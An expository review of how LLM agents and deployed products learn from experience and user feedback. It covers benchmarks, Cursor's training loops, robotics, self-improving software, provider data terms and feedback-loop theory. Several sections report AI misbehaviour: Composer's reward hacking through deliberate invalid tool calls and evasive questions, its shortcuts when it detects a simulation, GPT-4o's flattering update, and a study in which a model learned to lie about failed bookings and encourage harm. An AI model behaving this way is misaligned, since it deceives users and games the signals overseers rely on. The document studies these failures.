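Continual Learning Bench has not yet tested any system that updates its weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared learning through context, through weights and through both. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights, on 109 tasks in four environments. The model fixed bugs in the Python project xarray, managed files through simulated apps, took measurements in a simulated laboratory, and repaired faulty queries to a financial database.

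The model attempted each task 16 times, and its score was its success rate. It could learn from a task only after these attempts, so each score reflects what it had learned from earlier tasks. Mirtaheri and colleagues repeated every stream with the tasks in five different orders.

To learn through context, the model kept complete past attempts, including the results, in up to about 76,000 tokens. It followed one of four rules for what to keep, which combined two choices. When the space ran out, it either dropped its oldest attempts or stopped adding new ones, and it saved either all attempts or only successful ones. The researchers tested each rule with fixed weights, with GRPO and with SDPO, the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues. They also tested GRPO and SDPO without past attempts in context, for a total of fourteen mechanisms.

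The table shows success rates for the best rule, which was to save successful attempts until the space ran out.

| Learning | Xarray | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Past attempts in context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Past attempts and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

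Most of the improvement came from context. GRPO added only 2.2 points to the best rule's score, and it lowered the score in the app environment. GRPO helped more when the context was worse. It added 6.3 points and improved all 20 streams when the model saved failed attempts as well as successful ones and stopped when the space ran out.

SDPO alone slightly reduced the average, to 27.1%, and had mixed effects when combined with context. It used only three training steps per task, versus eight for GRPO, so the results don't show which method is better.

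All of these methods benefited from many attempts at the same task, which a deployed agent rarely gets. If every attempt at a bug had a 13% chance of success, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed. Some bugs are too hard for this estimate to hold exactly, but the model still collected far more worked solutions than it could have by attempting each task once. GRPO depends on repetition even more, because it learns by comparing attempts at the same task.

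### The checks that experienced agents skipped

When its context included past attempts, the model took fewer steps. It read less code, explored less of the laboratory, and almost stopped looking up how the simulated apps worked. This saved time, because the code, rooms and apps were largely the same from one task to the next. But the model also began to skip checks that the current task required.

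In the database environment, the model with past attempts in context increasingly submitted a repaired query without running any query first. On the last task of one stream, it ran no queries in 16 attempts, while the model with no past experience ran a query in all 16 of its attempts. All 32 attempts failed, but running a query at least gave the model a chance to notice a mistake.

Adding GRPO partly restored the checks while keeping most of the time savings. In one task, the model had to split a $119 electricity bill equally with three roommates. When it learned only from past attempts, it asked each roommate for $31.25 in one attempt and submitted without looking at the result. In an attempt with GRPO added, it calculated the correct share of $29.75 and read the payment requests back before submitting. Successful attempts rose from 10 to 16 out of 16, and the share of attempts that inspected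 the result rose from 6% to 44%.

Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that past attempts tend to lead the model to copy a procedure, and that GRPO corrects it when the copied procedure earns a low reward on the current task. This is plausible, but they observed only that checks and success rose together. Testing the explanation would require forcing or preventing the checks and seeing whether success changed.

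If the explanation is right, GRPO will restore only checks that affect the reward. In a laboratory task, the model had to melt some chocolate, measure its temperature and choose a box according to the result. In one attempt, and again in an attempt after GRPO training, it measured the pot instead of the chocolate but still picked the right box and passed.

### Which method suits which kind of change

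The best way to learn may depend on how an agent's work changes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on several kinds of change, mostly with Qwen3-8B. Two of the methods, ACE and GEPA, edit text and leave the weights fixed. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. The other methods include supervised fine-tuning, SDFT and GRPO.

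When the model had to learn unrelated subjects in turn, editing the instructions produced quick gains that didn't last. GEPA raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting accuracy in all three subjects.

To test how the methods handle changing facts, Harrington and colleagues used Wikipedia entries that editors altered between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA learned the most new facts but lost accuracy on facts that hadn't changed, and SDFT lost even more. GRPO improved on the changed facts without this loss. However, many of the edits changed only the formatting. After they removed these edits and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the accuracy loss on unchanged facts disappeared. SDFT now neither learned the new facts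 nor lost accuracy on the unchanged ones. GRPO still had the largest effect, but it scored only about 0.22 out of 1 on the last set of changes.

GRPO did badly at using companies' annual reports to predict whether their share prices would rise over the next 30 days. Share prices move for many reasons that aren't in the report, so bad reasoning often earned a reward. SDFT raised accuracy from about 50% to about 62% on reports from later years. The test had only 50 reports for each year, so a single year's score has a margin of error of about 13 points.

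The fourth test was closest to an agent's ordinary work. In an imitation of Gmail, an agent carried out chains of actions that each depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to an email. ACE raised the success rate of a model with 32 billion weights on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Although ACE did poorly on Continual Learning Bench, its playbook helped here because instructions for using Gmail apply to every chain.

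The results for methods that update weights should be read with care. Harrington and colleagues describe SDPO as "sequential DPO", a form of preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, but they cite Hübotter and colleagues, who use the name SDPO for their self-distillation method. The SDPO results therefore shouldn't count as evidence for or against self-distillation. Harrington and colleagues also changed SDFT by using the model from the previous stage as the teacher. This pulls the new model towards its old answers, which may be why it was slow to learn new facts.

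### When new weights beat context

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin et al., 2026) found a much larger advantage for learning by updating the model's weights. The agent, built on Qwen3-8B, had to obey several complicated rules while another model, acting as a user, tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker changed its approach as the agent improved, so a fixed defence was unlikely to work for long.

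The agent worked through 100 scenarios in five batches of 20. It had only one attempt at each, so GRPO could not be used. Instead, the system stored each conversation and used it in up to 50 training updates while the agent continued with new scenarios. In this experiment, SDPO refers to self-distillation.

The agent followed its rules in 27.2% of scenarios without learning, 24.1% with examples from earlier scenarios in its context, and 75.2% with SDPO. These final tests included scenarios the agent had trained on. In later batches it had not yet seen, the agent followed its rules in 61.2% of scenarios with SDPO and 28.3% with examples in its context. PPO and REINFORCE++, two reinforcement learning methods that can also learn from a single attempt, reached about 37% on those batches.

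Context may have failed here because the agent had little to look up. An agent that has seen where a project keeps its tests can use that fact in the next task, but a record of one manipulative conversation doesn't show it how to handle a different one. For that, the agent needs a general habit of following the rules under pressure, which training seems better suited to teach.

The model could learn from so few conversations only by reusing old ones. With REINFORCE++, using each conversation in up to 25 updates gave the best results. Using it in up to 50 made training unstable, because the model had by then changed too much from the version that produced the conversations.

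### What a frozen model learns from a correction

A model with fixed weights can learn a good deal from feedback that is informative enough. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested Spark, a memory system made by their employer, The Memory Company. Their agents handled 97 banking tasks with simulated customers and could already search about 700 policy documents.

After each conversation, an agent with memory wrote a short rule about what to do in a particular situation. In one version of the experiment, the agent knew only whether it had succeeded. In the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Mistral Large's success rate rose to 1.6 times its level without memory in the first version and 2.6 times in the second. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections.

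The notes also helped other models. Mistral Large gained 22.4 percentage points from notes written with Claude Sonnet 5, and Sonnet gained 6.6 points from Mistral's, so notes can keep some of their value when a firm changes models.

However, every agent attempted the same 97 tasks four times, and a correction after the first failure contained the solution to the next three attempts. In the first round, agents with memory did no better than agents without it, even though they were collecting lessons from other tasks. This suggests the notes helped mainly when the same task came back. That is useful at a bank, where many customers have the same problem, but it isn't evidence that an agent gets better at new problems. The feedback was also always correct, whereas feedback from customers often isn't.

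### Whether context alone could be enough

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from differences in what the agents had to learn. Context worked best when tasks shared facts or procedures, such as how an app works, while training worked best for skills that no single example could teach, as in Fallah and colleagues' experiment. Most jobs require both kinds of learning, so an agent that learns only through context might learn a firm's facts and procedures very well but keep making the same errors of judgement.

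The kind of feedback also matters. GRPO worked well with feedback from automatic checks but poorly with feedback from share prices. Tablan and colleagues found that correcting an agent helped much more than only telling it whether it was right or wrong.

Differences in model size make the two approaches harder to compare. The best results for context on Continual Learning Bench came from large commercial models, while the experiments that updated weights used models with eight or nine billion parameters. Larger models may make better use of their context, but self-distillation may also work better in them. None of these experiments updated the weights of a leading commercial model, so they can't show which approach gains more from a larger model.

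The length of each task's record may be the biggest problem for keeping past work in context. In the xarray environment, when the model saved both successful and failed attempts and dropped the oldest ones, the 76,000 tokens it kept covered only about six of the 21 earlier tasks, or roughly 12,000 tokens per task. The LessWrong essay's estimate that half of a million-token window could last 50 days assumed only 1,000 tokens per task. At 12,000, the same space would last about four days, or perhaps eight if the agent saved one attempt per task instead of up to two.

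Condensing its experience could let an agent keep working longer, but ACE and the notepad lost much of the benefit when they did this. Mem0's result with GPT-5.4 suggests that this loss is avoidable. Mem0 retrieves memories as they become relevant, so the context doesn't have to hold everything. But the longest stream in that benchmark had 120 short poker hands, and choosing the right ten memories will be harder after a year of work than after a few dozen tasks.

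Lessons stored in the weights can also remain after the context is gone. After an agent had learned through both weight updates and saved attempts, Mirtaheri and colleagues retested it on the xarray tasks it had already seen. It solved 43.8% of them with its new weights and its saved attempts, 32.1% with only the new weights, and 23.6% with only the saved attempts. Some of this may be memorisation of those tasks. Even so, an assistant that learned this way would keep part of its skill when its context filled up or was cleared.

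Learning through context alone could plausibly be enough for a capable model working on one project for a few days, and good notes might make it enough for weeks or months. For a job that lasts years, the experiments give more support to learning through both context and weight updates. But that support comes from small models that had reliable feedback, and the ones trained with GRPO also had many attempts at every task.

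## Products that already learn from their users

Companies have trained deployed systems on their users' behaviour for years, mostly to choose videos, products and advertisements. A recommendation system predicts what a person will respond to, and a click or a skip soon shows whether it was right. Ordinary use therefore gives the system a long stream of tasks with results, which had to be constructed for the experiments. Makers of coding assistants and robots have since built similar feedback loops. Most of the evidence about these products comes from the companies that sell them.

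### Recommendations that update every minute

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes a recommendation system that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, developed for its own services and for a product it sells to other businesses. One part of the model is a very large table with a row of numbers for each user, video and so on. The other is an ordinary neural network that turns the relevant rows into a prediction.

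The system pairs what it showed a person with what the person did, and trains on that example straight away. About once a minute, it copies the changed rows to the servers that handle users' requests. If 100,000 rows of 1,024 numbers change in a minute, it copies about 400 megabytes, while the whole model takes up several terabytes. The network's own weights change more slowly, so the system copies them only once a day.

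This design limits catastrophic forgetting because training on one person's clicks changes only that person's row. The memory slots of Lin and colleagues similarly keep new facts separate from old ones.

The system still has to process the feedback before using it. A person may buy something days after seeing it advertised, so the system keeps the record on disk until the purchase. Ignored items can outnumber clicked ones by orders of magnitude, so the system trains on only a sample of the ignored items and corrects its predictions to account for the sampling.

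Liu and colleagues measured the value of frequent updates using a week of public advertising data. They trained a model on the first five days and continued training it on the last two, varying how often they copied its new weights to the version that made predictions. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random clicked ad above a random ignored one.

| Time between updates | AUC with continued training | AUC without |
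|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Updating every half hour raised AUC by 0.37 percentage points, and updating every five hours achieved about two thirds of that. Liu and colleagues reported a far larger improvement in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, between 14% and 18% on each of seven days, but they don't explain how they calculated these percentages. If the model started with an AUC of about 79%, an improvement of 14% would take it to 90%, which is hard to reconcile with the first experiment. They may have measured the gain differently, or compared the system with a model that was badly out of date.

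They also point out that language barely changes over centuries, while a user's interests can change within a minute. Much of what their system learns is what particular people want at the moment. An assistant meant to become a better programmer has to learn something more lasting and general.

### Learning when to stay silent

Cursor, which makes coding tools, has described two loops that train models on its users' reactions. The older one improves Tab, a model that predicts a developer's next edit and suggests it; the developer presses the Tab key to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

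Sometimes a developer's next step is impossible to predict, and it is best to suggest nothing. In 2022, an outside researcher found that GitHub's Copilot handled this with a small separate model that used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the model's score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to make no suggestion in such cases.

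Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the developer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward will stay silent whenever it expects a lower chance. Jackson and colleagues use these numbers as an illustration. The real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

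Training then follows the policy gradient, a standard result in reinforcement learning:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\right].$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the state of the developer's code, $a$ is what the model does, $R$ is the reward, and $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ does $a$. As with GRPO, rewarded actions become more likely and penalised ones less likely. The formula holds only for on-policy data, so Cursor has to deploy each new version to users before it can calculate the next update. Each round takes one and a half to two hours.

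The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accept them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If developers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. That makes the editor less distracting, but the figures mostly show that Tab learned when not to make a suggestion, and give little sign that it learned to write better code.

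### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which can read and edit files, search a codebase and run commands. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding sessions. However, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, it is much easier to simulate a developer's computer than the developer. They therefore added a loop that trains Composer on real sessions:

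1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users who let the editor choose a model for them.
2. Software in the editor records how those users respond, over billions of tokens of interaction.
3. Cursor converts the responses into rewards.
4. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
5. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench.
6. If the tests find no significant regressions, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

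The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many checkpoints fail the tests, or how many days the cycle has run at full speed.

Speed matters here for the same reason as with Tab. If the cycle took a week, the records would come from a model several updates old. Training on these off-policy records would be harder, and Jackson and colleagues expect it would also be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

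A real session also gives the model only one attempt at each task. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an engineer from Cursor's infrastructure supplier explained that a simulation can run 16 or 128 attempts from the same starting point and compare them, as GRPO does. Dwarkesh Patel's objection to learning from deployment was that nobody can repeat real work this way. Cursor's loop suggests that a company can learn from single attempts if it has an enormous number of them. The rewards are so noisy that each update needs a large batch, which a company with few users would struggle to collect in five hours.

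Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5, a model it released in February 2026, by randomly assigning them to different users. The table shows the results. The examples use invented starting values and assume that the changes are relative.

| Measure | Reported change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% | from 80% to 81.8% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | from 10% to 9.7% |
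| Latency | −10.3% | from 30 seconds to 26.9 |

A randomised test is good evidence that the new version caused the difference, because other changes at the company affect both groups. The results therefore support the claim that a deployed agent can improve by training on its users' reactions. But the gains are small, and Cursor doesn't give the starting values, the number of users, the margins of error or how many five-hour cycles the gains took. The results also don't show whether progress continues at the same rate or soon levels off.

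Measures such as the share of edits that developers keep are also imperfect. A developer may keep an edit because she hasn't yet noticed the bug in it. An agent can also raise that share by attempting only safe edits, which is close to what Composer learned to do.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking in the Composer loop. The first involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure never counted against it.

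Policy gradient training could cause this even if none of the broken calls earned a reward. On a hard task, most of the model's attempts fail, and training makes those actions less likely. Examples with the broken call were discarded, so training never made that call less likely. As the alternatives became less likely, the broken call became more likely. Cursor fixed the flaw by keeping these examples and counting them as failures.

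In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, with no penalty for code it didn't write. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, but under this reward, no number of questions would have lowered Composer's score. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. Cursor hasn't published the new formula.

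Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which is what Cursor wants because nobody asked Tab for a suggestion. But a developer who gives Composer a task is waiting for the work. A reward that suits one product can therefore fail in another that seems very similar.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users but is also more likely to be noticed. In a simulation, a model that exploits the reward simply gets a higher score, whereas people with real work to do will complain. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. This is true, but in both of their examples the reward didn't capture what users wanted. Users also don't always object, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model more flattering.

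Simulated training has the same problem in another form. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes an exercise in which the agent has to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one attempt, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct part of an outside library. According to Sequoia Capital's podcast, Composer can sometimes detect that it is in a simulation, and it then tries tricks that it wouldn't use with a real developer.

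### How much of Composer comes from its users

Cursor has published more about training on live use than any other maker of coding agents described here, but most of Composer's ability seems to come from other sources. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the main stages of training. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot with about a trillion weights. It trained this model further on a large body of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated sessions with the same tools as the real product. For Composer 2.5, Cursor kept the same starting model and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before.

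Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, gave two reasons on the podcast for not training on live use alone. It is inefficient because computers stand idle while the company waits for users to respond. It also can't create a model from scratch, since people won't use an agent that isn't already good, and without users there is no feedback. His colleague from the infrastructure supplier called training on live use the "cherry on top", and Cassano hoped its contribution would one day be very large.

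Live use also helps Cursor indirectly. The company chooses its simulated tasks to match what developers most often ask for, and it builds its benchmark, CursorBench, from its own engineers' sessions. The median CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code and comes with a description of only 390 characters. In two well-known public benchmarks, the median is 7 to 10 lines, with descriptions of at least 1,185 characters. Knowing that real requests are this large and vague helps Cursor improve its simulated tasks, even if no user's session goes into the training data.

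Cursor has the users, the infrastructure and a strong reason to train on interaction data, yet it relied on far more synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 than for Composer 2. So far, this counts against the claim that interaction data will become the main source of improvement, at least in programming. Programming may be a special case, though, because companies can easily build practice tasks for it.

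Most users now respond to an edit within an hour, but an agent working on longer tasks in the background might get a response only every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues expect this rarer feedback to be clearer, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work. They are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, using local updates that could teach the agent a firm's own conventions.

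### Robots that learn from practice

Simulation is harder in robotics, where liquids pour, cardboard bends and shirts crumple. The company Physical Intelligence trains robots partly on their own attempts at real tasks. In Amin, Aniceto and colleagues' *π∗0.6* (2025), the model takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. It first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by people. It then improves at a particular task through a method called RECAP, which repeats these steps:

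1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert may take over the controls to correct a mistake.
2. A second model, called a value function, learns from all the attempts so far to estimate how long the robot still needs to finish.
3. The first model trains on every recorded movement, together with a label that marks whether the movement helped.

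The value function can be used to judge single movements when the only reward comes at the end. Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and the value function estimates that it needs 100 more steps. Ten steps later, the estimate would be 90 if the robot were on track. If the robot has dropped a sleeve and the estimate is 105, those movements get an advantage of −15. If the estimate had fallen to 80, the advantage would have been +10.

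The robot learns from both good and bad movements because each is labeled. When the robot is working, the software gives the model the "good" label, and the model produces movements it associates with good results. Labeling lets RECAP use demonstrations, corrections and attempts by older versions of the model, whereas Cursor needs fresh data from the current version. Being able to use older data matters for a robot because it gathers experience far more slowly than a code editor with 400 million requests a day.

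On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of jobs a robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and a third assembled boxes that a factory uses for packaging. Amin and colleagues improved each skill separately, and people had to label the attempts, so the process is closer to supervised practice than to a robot getting better on its own at whatever its owner asks.

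Physical Intelligence has also used data from companies that run its models. It reports that adding data from the robot company Weave to pretraining reduced missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50%. At another company, Ultra, a robot packed customers' orders for a full shift and worked without help 96.4% of the time. Because Weave's data went into the general model, it could also improve robots at other companies, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

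The successor may reduce the need to practise each task separately. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), one general model performs as well as models fine-tuned for single tasks, and it let a new robot fold laundry without any laundry data from that robot. If independent tests confirm this, much of what one robot learns could be useful to others. The company still expects customers to want their own versions, and in October 2026 it opened a beta service that lets them upload data and fine-tune its models for their robots.

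### Better software around the same model

Other companies leave the model unchanged and use records of its work to improve the rest of the system, including the model's instructions, its tools and the code that connects them. Replit does this with its agent, which builds complete applications from plain-language descriptions. ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026) summarizes Replit's own account of how the process works.

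A program called Telescope reconstructs users' sessions from messages, tool calls and errors, writes a short summary of what went wrong in each, and groups similar summaries together. A small group can reveal a fault that would barely affect overall averages. An agent then reads the affected sessions, proposes a repair, and tests it on ViBench, Replit's benchmark for building working applications. Replit also tests most changes on some of its users before releasing them to everyone.

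In one case, Telescope found a small but growing group of sessions in which the agent was setting up new projects badly. The loop proposed a fix and added a test for the fault, engineers approved the change, and Replit released it the same day. User sentiment then recovered. The summary gives no figure for the agent's overall improvement.

Accounts differ on how much of the loop runs without people. According to ZenML's summary, engineers decide what to release and which problems deserve attention. But in a talk quoted in CEOInterviews' *Amjad Masad on self-improving AI*, Replit's chief executive describes an agent that analyses sessions every night, writes changes to the instructions and tests them in production. "That's autonomous now," he says. Perhaps the agent starts trials by itself and engineers decide which changes to keep, but neither account confirms this.

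OpenAI and the investment company Thrive Holdings built Tax AI for Crete, a network of more than 30 accounting firms. It prepared about 7,000 tax returns in its first season. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system improves from accountants' corrections. It compares each return it drafted with the one the accountant filed, field by field, and groups the differences. When the same mistake keeps appearing, such as leaving out the number of days a client rented out a property, the system turns the examples into a test. OpenAI's coding agent Codex then looks for the cause, changes the software and runs the test again. Engineers decide whether to release the change.

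At launch, Tax AI filled in at least 75% of fields correctly on only a quarter of returns. Six weeks later, it did so on 86% of returns. The returns became more complicated as the season went on, so easier work doesn't explain the rise. However, new products usually improve quickly after launch through ordinary engineering, and the account doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the loop. Rental properties alone took about six weeks and "substantial engineering oversight" to get right.

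The accountants' corrections give far more information than a thumbs-down, because a filed return supplies an answer for every field. But Srinivasan and colleagues found that many differences from the filed return weren't errors. An accountant might prefer to enter a figure differently, or the tax software might have carried a value over from the previous year. People had to sort these cases out before the system could learn from them.

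The newsletter article *Most "self-improving" AI agents don't actually improve* examined nine self-improvement loops in use and found that only Replit and Tax AI had disclosed enough to justify calling theirs self-improving. It argues that this is because a loop needs a continuing supply of real results to check itself against, and these are slow and expensive to get outside programming.

Hou and colleagues ask whether the system or a person draws the lesson, and by that standard these products fall somewhere in the middle. The agent finds the fault and writes the fix, but people choose the goal and, at least in Tax AI, approve every change. Like written notes, these changes are easy to undo, and most should still be useful when the company switches to a better model.

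### What the largest providers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have far more users than Cursor, but they have published much less about how those users' conversations improve their models. At the end of 2025, all three had different terms for consumers and businesses. OpenAI could train on conversations in the consumer version of ChatGPT unless the user opted out. In August 2025, Anthropic had begun asking users of its free and individual paid plans whether it could train on their chats. If they agreed, it kept the data for up to five years. Google could use conversations in its consumer Gemini app to improve its models unless users turned this off in their activity settings.

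By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't train on business customers' conversations or on data sent through their paid APIs unless the customer agreed. Google made a similar promise to customers of its Workspace office software and its paid Gemini API, although it could use data from the free version of the API.

The companies don't necessarily train on the conversations that these terms allow them to use. None of the terms specify how many conversations are used in training, how the company turns them into a training signal, or how much they improve the model. Cursor also withholds some of these details. Cassano declined to say on Sequoia Capital's podcast what reward Composer trains on.

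The three companies also don't publish a full record of when they change a model's weights. Jackson and colleagues write in their post about Tab that releases usually come a few months apart, but they cite no source, and Cursor competes with some of these companies. A provider can also update a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Social media claims that a chatbot changes daily aren't good evidence of new weights, because its answers can also change when the company edits its instructions or sends a request to a different model, or by chance.

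Providers have promised not to learn from organisations' records by default, which is a serious obstacle to Patel's idea that one model could learn every job from its copies. A provider could still learn from people who do their work on personal accounts, or from firms that agree to share their data. Otherwise, the lessons from most workplaces will stay in each firm's own notes, tools and private copies of the model.

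## Feedback loops between a learning system and its users

Companies that train a system on user interactions treat users' reactions as evidence of what they want, but the system influences that evidence. Users react only to what it shows them, using it may change their habits and opinions, and some of its output ends up in later training data. So even if a provider gathers more data every year, as in the economic models where better quality increases market share, it may learn less from that data than the amount suggests.

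### Retraining on data that the model has changed

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative because they change what they predict. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from one fixed distribution. In their framework, a model with weights $\theta$ produces its own distribution of data, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, once a company uses it. The model's performative risk is its average loss $\ell$ on those data:

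$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A company can't measure this directly for a model it hasn't released. It usually collects data under the current model, $\theta_t$, and trains the next one to fit them:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is a stable point if retraining it on the data its deployment produces returns the same model. No other model fits that data better, but a different model might do better on the data its own deployment would produce.

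*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the stable point is the worst possible model. Its formula also fits an invented example, an assistant whose answers can range from no explanation ($\theta = 0$) to a full explanation ($\theta = 1$). The amount of explanation users want, $z$, grows as they get used to it, so that $z = 0.75\theta$. The value of an answer is $\theta z - \theta^2/2$, where the second term is the effort of reading it. For any given $z$, the best amount of explanation is $\theta = z$. The developer starts with full explanations and retrains repeatedly.

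| Times retrained | Amount of explanation | Value expected from the old data | Value once users adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Every retraining looks like an improvement in the developer's data. A short randomised test would also show an improvement, because users' appetites wouldn't have had time to change. Yet the process ends with no explanations and a value of zero, while the value would have stayed at 0.25 if the developer had kept the first model.

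Whether this happens depends on how strongly users respond to the system. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a condition under which retraining always settles at a single stable point. The example meets this condition because its response is 0.75, and the condition requires it to be below 1. The stable point is the worst outcome when the response is above 0.5, as it is here, and the best when it is below 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if the response is weak enough. But these guarantees require a loss with a single, bowl-shaped minimum, which large neural networks don't have, so retraining a language model might not settle.

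Minimising performative risk wouldn't necessarily serve users either. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a coin tends to follow the prediction. With suitable numbers, the stable model predicts heads with 75% probability, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The model with the lowest performative risk predicts 83%, and heads comes up 77% of the time. Its prediction is further from the actual frequency, but its risk is lower because it has made the coin easier to predict. A company that trained a recommendation system this way would reward it for making users more predictable.

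### An update that was too agreeable

A clear case of a deployed language model learning to please its users is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

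A made-up example shows how a modest change in weighting could push a model towards flattery. A user shares a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply gets the higher reward, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply gets the higher reward, 0.72 to 0.68, and training reinforces flattery.

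None of OpenAI's checks stopped the release. The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial partly relied on the same signal that had helped cause the problem.

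The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's two reports explain the cause slightly differently. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The second attributes the problem to several changes and calls this an early assessment. Neither describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. The incident shows that a deployed model can become too agreeable after training on ratings, but it covers only one round of training and release, so it doesn't show how agreeable a model would become after repeated rounds.

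OpenAI immediately changed the model's instructions for live users and restored the old version. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let concerns about behaviour block a launch, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The reports give no results for these measures.

### What ratings could teach a model over several rounds

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the loop with Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety. In each of several rounds, the model talked to users simulated by other language models and then trained on their ratings of its replies.

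The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, and it differed by situation:

- In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted encouragement.
- When a flight-booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it agreed with users however extreme their views were.

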